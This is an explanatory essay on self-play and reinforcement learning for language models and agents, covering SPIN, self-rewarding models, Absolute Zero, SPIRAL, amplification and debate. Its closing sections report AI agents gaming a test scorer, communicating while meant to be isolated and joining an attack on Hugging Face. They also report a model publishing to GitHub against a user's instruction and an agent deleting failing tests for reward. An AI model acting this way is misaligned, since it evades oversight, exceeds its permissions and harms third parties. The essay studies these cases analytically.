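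Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar argument in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He wrote that reinforcement learning researchers had long concentrated on algorithms and paid less attention to the environment and to what the agent knows beforehand. He argued that this prior knowledge turned out to matter most, and that it came from language pretraining, which does not use reinforcement learning.

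The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Karpathy and Yao mostly discuss how training can begin, while Silver and Sutton discuss how far it can go. The evidence clearly favours starting with prior knowledge. The Minecraft agent with random weights never reliably collected a log, and R1-Zero could learn from its attempts at competition problems because it could already solve some of them. Even AlphaProof, the closest counterpart to AlphaGo Zero in mathematics, began with a pretrained language model.

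How far this kind of learning can go is much less certain. Yue and colleagues' results make it less likely that present methods will soon take language models well beyond their training data. But most of their experiments involve small models that write a single answer and get a single score. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, or many rounds of interaction with an environment, could overcome the limit they found, and they cite Silver and Sutton's essay in support.

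The idea that demonstrations can be discarded helped DeepSeek when applied only to SFT. R1-Zero, which was trained without any demonstrations of how to reason, did better on olympiad problems than the finished R1. Demonstrations chosen for immediate performance may even hinder later training. *Primitives and Paths* cites evidence that a model that scores higher than another after SFT can score lower than it after reinforcement learning. Still, DeepSeek needed demonstrations to make the model's output readable, and training small models to copy R1's solutions helped them more than reinforcement learning did.

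The intuition is misleading when applied to all human data. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determined a winner from its first random game, whereas a language model has no source of correct answers before it can write. Nobody has tested whether human text also limits what a language model can eventually learn, because nobody has trained a capable one without it.

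## Self-play where no rule decides the winner

A language model can compete with a copy of itself as easily as a Go program can. Both copies answer the same question, and training makes the better answer more likely. But something has to judge which answer is better. If the judge is a third copy of the model, training may only reinforce the model's existing preferences.

### What self-play needs

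In Go, two players have exactly opposite interests, and the rules settle every game. Jang explained how the rules do this in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview. People end a game by agreeing on who controls what, which takes judgement, and they play on if they disagree. Programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer counts stones and the empty points that only one side's stones touch, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. But the count can credit a player with points that any human would consider lost, so programs have to play much further towards the end.

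Let $v(\pi,\pi')$ be the average result of policy $\pi$ against policy $\pi'$, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, when each plays both colours equally often. The game is zero-sum, so $v(\pi,\pi') = -v(\pi',\pi)$. An equilibrium strategy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$v(\pi^*,\pi') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } \pi'$$

so no opponent can beat it on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. A player who chooses rock half the time, and the other two a quarter each, loses 0.25 points a round to an opponent who always chooses paper. In self-play, the opposing copy can discover this, and training then discourages the habit. (Simple self-play can also go round in circles, as in StarCraft.)

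Answering a question involves no opponent. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems are two-player zero-sum games by default. A developer can turn a question into such a game by comparing two answers and rewarding only the better one, but must still choose a judge. The game has an equilibrium with any judge, but it consists of answers that the judge ranks, on average, at least as high as any alternative, whether or not they are true.

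If the copies' interests aren't opposed, the outcome can be worse. For example, two copies rewarded whenever their answers agree can earn the maximum reward by answering "7" to every question.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a less obvious case, in which a model's reward for an answer is the log-probability it already gives that answer. Each round trains the new policy so that its log-ratio to the old one matches this reward, up to a constant. If training fits the target exactly, the result is

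$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y\mid x)} = \pi_t(y\mid x)^2$$

An answer that starts with a probability of 50%, against alternatives at 30% and 20%, rises to 66%, then 87%, then 98%. This is useful if the model's most likely answer is usually right, and R1-Zero's improvement under majority voting suggests that it often is in mathematics. When the most likely answer is wrong, the same process makes the model more confident in it.

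### SPIN: playing against the training data

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, avoided the need for a judge by deciding the winner in advance. In their method, SPIN, the current model answers prompts from an SFT dataset. Training then teaches a new model to tell the dataset's answers from the old model's, and the new model writes the answers for the next round. With $y$ for the dataset's answer, $y'$ for the old model's and $p_t$ for the old model, the loss is the average of

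$$\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right), \qquad \ell(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})$$

This is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer always the preferred one. The old model's answer loses even when it is better.

The process stops when the model matches the data. At that point $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so the quantity in the large brackets averages zero whatever the new model is. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss is then at least $\ell(0)$, and the old model already achieves that by staying as it is. Before that point, the ideal update is

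$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the first appears 80% of the time in the data but only 20% of the time in the model's output. With $\lambda$ at 2, the model's probability of giving the first answer rises to 50%, then 67%, and continues towards 80% without passing it, whereas AlphaGo's self-play had no data frequency to converge to.

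Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on the same dataset. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point together. More passes of ordinary SFT added less than one point. After two rounds, the model did better than one trained by DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

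For example, when asked how commuters travel in Southampton, the original model invented percentages for cars, buses, bikes and walking. The dataset's answer said it had no current data and described the options in general terms. After one round, the model did the same.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits performance. They describe the target as human data, but the dataset, UltraChat, consists of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, so the limit in this experiment was another chatbot's performance. SPIN is closer to an improved form of imitation than to AlphaGo's self-play.

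### Self-Rewarding Language Models: the model as its own judge

A judge that improves along with the model might remove the ceiling. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this at Meta with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of answering and 1,630 examples of judging. Each round then went as follows:

- A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each.
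- The same model scored every answer out of five, three times over, and the researchers averaged the scores.
- The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, unless their scores were equal.
- DPO trained the next model on these pairs, 3,964 of them for the second model and 6,942 for the third.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length, relative to first | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
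|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (SFT only) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1.0 | 60.3% |
| Second | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1.4 | 59.3% |
| Third | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2.3 | 57.7% |

GPT-4 judged which model's answer was better. Yuan and colleagues also compared a smaller set of answers themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, and ranked the models in the same order. Longer answers tend to get higher ratings, so part of the gain may come from length. The gain did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues think this suggests that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

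The model became only slightly better at judging without further human examples of judging. It agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time before it saw any such examples. Training on examples drawn from human rankings raised this by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-training added another 3.0. Unlike a Go program's count of the board, the model's judgements also depended heavily on how the scoring instructions were worded. Under a different five-point scale, the model without judging examples agreed with people only 26.6% of the time.

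Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations and expect the effect to saturate in realistic settings. One likely cause is that scores bunch together as answers improve. Many answers already scored 4 in the initial judging data, and tied answers provide no preference pairs for training. Another likely cause is that the same model writes and judges the answers. If it has learned a false claim, it will both write the claim and mark it as correct, and further rounds won't expose the error.

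*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics and has the model judge individual steps instead. It also describes a variant in which the model judges its own judgements. This may make the judging more consistent, but it still adds no outside information.

### Absolute Zero: Python as the referee

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a model set its own problems but used Python to determine the answers. Each problem involved a program, an input and an output. The model had to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that made the program produce a given output, or write a program that fit several examples of inputs and outputs. For the first two types, the model proposed a program and an input, and Python ran the program to get the output. The researchers rejected programs that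 failed, used certain risky packages or gave different outputs on two runs.

One model both proposes and solves, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. A correct solution earns 1. If the model solves a proposed problem in a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, the proposal earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

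This reward is highest for problems the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours problems of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a problem solved once gets a reward of 0.875 and one solved four times gets 0.5, even though a pass or fail carries most information when the two are equally likely.

The coder version of Qwen2.5-7B improved on both programming and mathematics benchmarks, though it had practised only on its own programming problems. The table compares it with models trained from other versions of Qwen2.5-7B on problems that people had collected:

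| Model | Collected problems | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | n/a | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

It had the best average, but models specialized in mathematics still scored higher in that subject. Larger coder models gained more: 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from an existing method that used collected problems. Since Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards, Llama's smaller gain may be a better measure of what the method itself contributes.

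Training the proposer mattered little. With the ordinary 7B model, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. The average still reached 45.4 when the researchers only prompted the model to write new problems and trained it just to solve them. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on problems with reliable answers. Showing the proposer earlier problems, so that it would write different ones, mattered more than training it. Without those examples, the average fell to 43.8.

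"Zero data" refers only to the reinforcement learning stage, since the starting model, like R1-Zero's, had already learned from human text. Python checks whether an answer is correct, but not what else the model writes. The trained Llama model produced a chain of thought about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

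### SPIRAL: board games and poker as practice for reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, went back to actual games. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game, and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The only reward was the result. Training ran for 400 steps, and the researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning that had nothing to do with the games. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games that a stronger Qwen model had played:

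| Starting model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's answers | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation every time, but only base models made large gains. The two models that were already post-trained gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of what the base models learned may have been basic. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, its win rate rose from 18.7% to 59.5%, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6%.

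Using the same model on both sides caused a problem that a fixed opponent would not. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a plain policy gradient rewards moving first as well as moving well. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a running average of the reward, kept separately for each role in each game. If a win scores 1 and the first player averages +0.3, the second averages −0.3, so a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning, and its text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

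The comparison with fixed opponents supports the case for self-play. Models that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but their benchmark scores levelled off below those of models trained by self-play. The self-play model also kept winning about half its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that its opponent stayed challenging. That figure is weak evidence of progress, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half.

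### Amplification: search without a game

Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, have borrowed from AlphaGo Zero for cases where no rule gives the answer. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described one version in an October 2017 blog post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. His version keeps the loop in which search improves on the policy and the policy then learns to predict the search's choices, but it does not need an opponent.

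He replaces search with many calls to the model. If the question is whether to repair an old car, for example, one copy might split it into the cost of repairs, the price of another car and how long each would last. Other copies answer the parts, and one combines the results. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer directly, and the next round starts from this better model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents this as a way to build a training signal for tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge.

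The loop is attractive for safety because it needs no reward function, which might fail to capture what people want. Christiano hoped that a model with good intentions would keep them if it merely thought for longer. This assumes that combining answers improves them without corrupting the aims behind them, and that training copies the result faithfully.

Critics questioned each part. A commenter on the post noted that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both sides play at random, which gives the search a signal that amplification lacks. If the copies get a subquestion wrong, the combined answer may be wrong too, and nothing in the loop reveals it. According to a critique on the website of MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, because parts that carry out a technical procedure without understanding it can't tell whether the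 system is using it for good or evil. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) adds that people usually measure a Go program's success on a single scale, without distinguishing capability from alignment. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore no evidence that amplification would preserve good intentions.

AlphaProof's success and DeepSeek's failure with search partly test whether the loop improves ability, but not whether it preserves a model's aims.

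### Debate: training against an opponent to inform a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) keeps the contest between agents but has a person decide the winner instead of the rules. Two agents trained by self-play take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The method relies on each agent to point out what the judge would otherwise miss in its opponent's statements.

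Go shows how this could work. A beginner can't tell who is ahead in a complicated position. But two experts who disagree can play it out, and the beginner only has to count the points at the end. The beginner sees only one line of play, but it is informative because each expert chose the strongest moves available.

Irving and colleagues make the same point with complexity theory. A judge with limited time who is given a short proof to check can settle only questions in the class NP. If two debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class covers every problem a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time, and is believed to be much larger than NP.

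In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed over which pixels to show it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This is an easy case for honesty because the agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not make any up.

The honest side may not have the advantage when debaters argue in words. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that the opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it to show the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has a winning strategy that needs only limited computation. The paper argues that self-play is safe in such a game because honesty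 gets a higher reward on average. The guarantee depends on a verifier that follows the protocol, a stricter requirement than having a person listen to two arguments.

Results with language models are encouraging so far. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges are more accurate when the debaters have been trained through self-play. But debate training rewards whatever convinces the judge, so debaters would learn to exploit any consistent bias in the judge, just as policies exploit a reward model.

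### How far self-play can go

Improvement from self-play has a limit, even in games. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, and once a policy plays perfectly, more games can't make it harder to beat. In Go, the limit is so far off that progress can look endless.

The expectation was misleading for language models without an independent judge. SPIN could only move a model closer to its dataset, and the self-rewarding model's judgement improved by three points while its answers more than doubled in length. The expectation was more useful when Python or the rules of a game decided the result, because a model could then generate as much practice as its developers could afford. The value of that practice is limited by how far it carries over to other work. The evidence so far comes from small models, with much larger gains for Qwen than for Llama. Debate might extend self-play to questions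 that no program can check, but only as far as people can judge the arguments.

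## Agents that act over many turns: where the game comparison becomes useful again

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, read what they return and try again before it submits its work. Training one by reinforcement learning looks much more like training a game player than RLHF did, because the agent acts, its environment responds, and it receives a score after many such exchanges.

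### What changes when the environment answers

The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes preference tuning as a decision problem with only one step. An agent takes many steps and sees only part of its environment, as AlphaStar saw only the enemy units near its own. *Agent-R1* (2025) adds that treating each token as an action is adequate for a single answer but becomes restrictive once a program or a website responds to the model.

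It is more natural to treat each turn as one action, where a turn is everything the model writes before the environment responds. In *SAPO* (2026), for example, the model writes reasoning and then a command, but the environment receives only the command, much as a Go opponent sees only the move. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. That is far more tokens than a Go game has moves, but the number of turns is close to the roughly 75 moves each player makes.

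Early choices also limit later ones. A model writing a proof can discard its first paragraph and start again, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file has to work without it. And many of these tasks can be checked automatically. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) gives its agents one score between 0 and 1 after the last turn. Software tests are less exact than the rules of Go, but they don't depend on a labeler's taste.

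### Ten turns to fix a bug

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and its reward is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. It starts with a 40% chance of success. The chances below are invented examples of what a perfectly accurate value function would predict after each turn.

| Turn | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests and reads the error | 45% | +0.05 |
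| 2 | Finds the function that fails | 50% | +0.05 |
| 3 | Edits a helper that many other functions use | 20% | −0.30 |
| 4 | Runs the tests and sees new failures | 25% | +0.05 |
| 5 | Patches one of the new failures | 15% | −0.10 |
| 6 | Reads the other functions that use the helper | 30% | +0.15 |
| 7 | Restores the helper | 50% | +0.20 |
| 8 | Reads the failing function line by line | 60% | +0.10 |
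| 9 | Corrects a comparison in it | 90% | +0.30 |
| 10 | Runs the tests and submits | 100% | +0.10 |

With credit per episode, every token gets the same advantage of +0.60, which is the reward minus the starting chance of success. Training therefore reinforces the bad edit at turn 3 as much as the correct one at turn 9. As Zhang points out, when one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes a run fail, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

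Credit per turn uses PPO's formula with turns in place of tokens. With no discounting, the surprise at each turn is the change shown in the table. The surprises add up to 0.60, the same total as before, but the bad edit now gets −0.30.

That figure assumes $\lambda$ is 0, so later turns don't count. At 0.95 the edit gets +0.32, and at 1 it gets +0.50, because this agent recovered and passed. Over many attempts, the settings agree on average. The agent succeeds in one attempt out of five after the edit, so at $\lambda = 1$ the edit gets +0.50 once and −0.50 four times, which averages −0.30. A low $\lambda$ gives that number in a single attempt, provided the value function is right. If the value function's estimate doesn't drop until the tests fail at turn 4, the agent is penalized for running the tests rather than for the edit.

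Assigning credit to each token could in principle be even more precise. The damage at turn 3 comes from the few tokens that name the wrong function, and the rest of the edit follows from them. But the value network would have to estimate the value of thousands of half-written commands. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that environments run a command only when it is complete, so it places each turn's reward on the turn's last token.

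A $\lambda$ of 0.95, which failed on long answers, also becomes usable again when it is applied per turn instead of per token. If the agent writes 300 tokens a turn, turns 3 and 9 are 1,800 tokens apart. Applied per token, $\lambda$ gives a surprise at turn 9 a weight of about $10^{-40}$ at turn 3. Applied per turn, it gives a weight of 0.74.

Discounting becomes usable for the same reason, but it can teach the agent to rush. Suppose the agent can submit at turn 6 with an 80% chance of success, or test its fix for four more turns and submit with a 95% chance. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, testing first is worth 0.87 and submitting at turn 6 is worth 0.76. With a factor of 0.95, testing first is worth 0.60 and submitting at turn 6 is worth 0.62, so the agent would learn to skip the testing.

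*Turn-PPO* (2025) puts this into practice. It treats the whole exchange up to the latest prompt as the state and the whole reply as the action, and with only one turn it reduces to the single-answer case. It reports that two concurrent projects, GEM and ST-PPO, also found GRPO limited on multi-turn tasks. Both usually got better results from turn-level PPO, particularly on long and complex tasks.

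### RAGEN: small agents that stop reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, looked at what goes wrong when methods designed for single answers train an agent. They used four environments:

- Bandit is a single choice between two slot machines with uncertain payouts, each named after a profession.
- Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which a box pushed into a corner stays there.
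- Frozen Lake is a walk across slippery ice, where a step does not always go the way the agent intended.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find and buy a suitable product.

The models were small, with half a billion parameters for the first three tasks and 3 billion for WebShop. Each round of training used eight starting situations, with 16 attempts at each and at most five turns per attempt.

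Training succeeded on WebShop with both PPO and GRPO, but on Bandit and Sokoban the models improved for a while and then collapsed. PPO collapsed later than GRPO on those two. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, probably because the agent's moves slip at random, which makes it hard for a value function to predict the outcome. The models gave varied reasons for their choices early in training but later repeated fixed phrases, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap.

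A drop in the spread of rewards across attempts was an early sign of the collapse. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread fell sharply at step 40, while the average reward held up until about step 90. Wang and colleagues therefore tried training only on the starting situations where the results varied most. Keeping the most varied three quarters delayed the collapse on Frozen Lake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the most varied half prevented it.

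They present the collapse as a problem of multi-turn training, but the evidence for this is weak. Bandit lasts only one turn, and the *DAPO* runs also lost variety while writing single answers. Removing the KL penalty helped here, unlike in AlphaStar and Minecraft, perhaps because five turns are too few for a skill to fade before the agent needs it.

The change in the model's reasoning is a clearer departure from single-answer training. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, whereas the Sokoban model's reasoning shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. By then the reasoning helped little, as models trained on Sokoban solved 21.5% of the puzzles with written reasoning and 20.7% without it. When the researchers changed the puzzle's vocabulary, the model without reasoning did better, by 26.2% to 18.8%. In Bandit, reasoning raised the score from 81% to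 100%, though it also became shorter.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the sparse, delayed reward, which doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. Some models described a situation that did not exist and still earned a high reward. AlphaGo's self-play update had the same weakness, since it reinforced the blunders in every won game, but here the weakness affects the model's account of what it is doing. Model size may also matter, since a half-billion-parameter model that solves a fifth of its puzzles produces little good reasoning to reinforce.

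The number of moves an agent makes between observations also matters. Models limited to one move per turn solved 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 33.6% with up to six moves and 22.3% with up to seven. Part of the early rise may come simply from having more moves, because five turns of one move each allow only five in total. The drop at seven fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that longer sequences between observations add noise.

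No standard remedy exists yet. Zhang counts 56 credit-assignment methods in papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, and 35 of them deal at least partly with agents. Zhang does not rank the methods because the papers' tests are too different to compare.

### What an agent still lacks that a game player has

A language-model agent begins with broad pretraining, which changes what reinforcement learning has to do. WebShop was the most realistic of the four environments in *RAGEN*, and training went best there. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's knowledge of language, which gave it high rewards from the start. An agent with random weights would have started learning Sokoban much more easily than online shopping.

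An agent's actions also vary much more in kind than Go moves, which always place a stone on a point. A single turn may contain a line of reasoning, a search query, a note for later and a change to a file. Zhang argues that a method for assigning credit can't treat these as interchangeable.

Copying the agent's situation is a bigger obstacle. A Go program can duplicate a position exactly, try two moves and compare the results. A coding agent's developers can sometimes do this by saving the state of a virtual machine, but nobody can restore a live website or unsend an email. Feeding the same text back into the model does not restore the situation, because the text leaves out whatever the agent never saw.

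Zhang shows that this can even hide whether an action helped. Suppose a website has two equally likely hidden states. The agent happens to press the left button in one state and the right button in the other, and succeeds every time. The left button might work in both states and the right button in only one, or the reverse might be true. The records would be identical, but the left button's average success rate would be 50 percentage points higher than the right's in the first case and 50 points lower in the second. Telling the two cases apart would require going back and pressing the other button.

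Finally, the task has no complete set of rules. A Go program can't make an illegal move because the software rejects it. An agent fixing a bug can do anything its permissions allow, including deleting the failing test, and it may get the same reward as it would for fixing the bug. Assigning credit to individual turns would not help, because it would correctly attribute the reward to the deletion.

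Methods developed for games, especially value functions and assigning credit to each step, are worth trying again on language model agents that act over many turns. They work less well than in games when developers can't replay a situation, and they don't fix a score that leaves out part of the task.

### Do agents pursue the score?

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, an OpenAI agent learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Cases like this led to a well-known safety worry that reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue the score by whatever means work, and that more capable systems would do so more dangerously.

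In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Turner argues that this misdescribes models trained with RLHF, because the reward controls the strength of the updates to the network, as the policy-gradient formulas show, and the trained policy need not represent the reward or care about it. He also thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something that the system wants.

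He also distinguishes the boat's behaviour from the future danger that people have in mind. The boat went in circles because training had directly reinforced it for doing so. The feared system would decide by itself to raise its own score although training never reinforced that behaviour, so the boat is not evidence for that danger.

Turner limits his claim to pretraining followed by light RLHF and excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. A commenter asked about models that learn for a very long time in environments that reward outcomes, until they pursue goals in a wide range of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". But he still did not find it obvious that disaster would follow by default.

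Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, uses a game to explain the difference between the two kinds of training. He imagines a version of AlphaZero that learns only by playing against paid online workers, from beginners to experts, instead of against itself. The workers affect the model, but it learns to exploit the weaknesses in their play, perhaps with strategies that none of them would have thought of. It does not learn to imitate them or do what they want.

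In RLHF, people can encourage a behaviour by choosing the answer that shows more of it. Byrnes points out that the Go workers would have to wait for the behaviour and then lose on purpose. This fails if the program is already certain to win, and it is hardly workable for traits such as a cautious style, which extends over a whole game. He uses the example to discuss whether parents train their children, who he thinks learn much more like the Go program than like a model trained with RLHF.

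Byrnes's example supports Turner's distinction for RLHF, but it also shows why the distinction offers little reassurance about agents, whose reward comes from what happens in an environment. The people in that environment are in the position of the Go workers rather than the labelers. Byrnes is much more pessimistic about AI than Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whose work Turner's post quotes at length.

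In the LessWrong comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, people disagreed even about AlphaZero. One commenter held that tree search directly maximizes reward. Turner answered that he would call such a system reward-driven if most of its optimization came from the search, but that AlphaZero was still extremely good without search. In a separate exchange, another reader objected that, with enough search, AlphaZero converges on the true results of the game. Go programs rewarded for winning, whatever the margin, will give up territory when ahead to make the win safer. PPO and GRPO involve no such search, which supports Turner's description for most language-model agents.

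A policy can still learn to plan even if the update that trained it is simple. Another commenter warned that people who see policy gradients as merely strengthening some runs over others may wrongly conclude that such training can't produce intelligent, goal-directed behaviour. A later review on the same page raises the most serious objection, which is that systems have already moved beyond the RLHF Turner had in mind. It adds that training isn't safe just because it falls short of the reward-maximizing policy.

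### Two reports from the summer of 2026

By 2026 there was evidence from the kind of agents Turner had excluded. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had given its agents tasks from a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages when they should have been isolated, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

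This is close to what game-playing agents would lead us to expect, except that these agents reasoned explicitly about how they would be scored, and nothing suggests that the boat's policy did. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents already had answers that would have passed, but wrongly expected them to fail because of a check that OpenAI had not switched on.

Other details fit the intuition poorly. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, which an agent concerned only with its own score would not do. The agents' reasoning also showed that they were generally inclined to help their peers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* mentions one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and declined to take part.

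The circumstances were also unusual, because many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible and could not pass them honestly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators studied only those that joined the exchange of messages. The results therefore don't show how often such agents misbehave on ordinary tasks. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they say those agents were often unreliable.

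OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it tended to keep trying where earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. In one case, the user had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model published them there after about an hour of trying. OpenAI paused access and later restored it with stronger monitoring.

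That example may not be about a score, since the model followed one written instruction over another. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. So some unwanted behaviour may come from forgetting a restriction rather than trying to get around it. OpenAI gives no figures for this and is reporting on its own product.

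An agent that acts over more turns has more chances to do something unwanted, even if the model's aims don't change. If the chance is 1% at each turn, independent of the other turns, the chance of it happening at least once is 10% over ten turns and 63% over 100. OpenAI concludes that a monitor has to judge the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to an unacceptable outcome.

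#### What an incident can show about training

These incidents show that agents trained with current methods can put great effort into a task's scoring instead of the task itself, but they don't show which part of the training was responsible. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. Pretraining could have contributed, since models learn from text that includes plenty about cheating on tests and how graders work.

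Wijk and colleagues report, but did not check, OpenAI's statement that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May. Under Turner's distinction, it matters whether runs that used the boards earned higher rewards. If they did, training would have reinforced the habit directly, as it did with the boat. If they did not, the behaviour in July was an unintended generalization from something else, which is the case Turner considered unsupported in 2024. Fixing the reward in the affected environments might be enough to stop a directly reinforced habit, but it would not reliably prevent an unintended generalization.

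Developers could separate them by running the same tasks on versions of the model saved before and after each stage of training, and by training further copies with the impossible tasks removed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to investigate whether misbehaviour stems from particular reinforcement learning runs. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

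The length of training episodes may affect what kind of goal a model learns. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said in a June 2026 interview that developers run reinforcement learning over a week at most, not a year. He would therefore expect models to learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-term goals. The July attack looks more like grabbing short-term reward, since it grew out of attempts to pass a test, but a few days of transcripts could not rule out an ambitious long-term goal.

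The intuition that a trained system will pursue its score was misleading for chatbots that had only light RLHF, where people judged each answer directly and the model took no further actions. It is much more useful for agents that learn from automatic checks over many turns, where it rightly draws attention to the difference between passing the check and doing the job. It is still unproven as an account of what such agents want, and the agents that gave up their own chance of a pass are a reason to doubt its simplest form.
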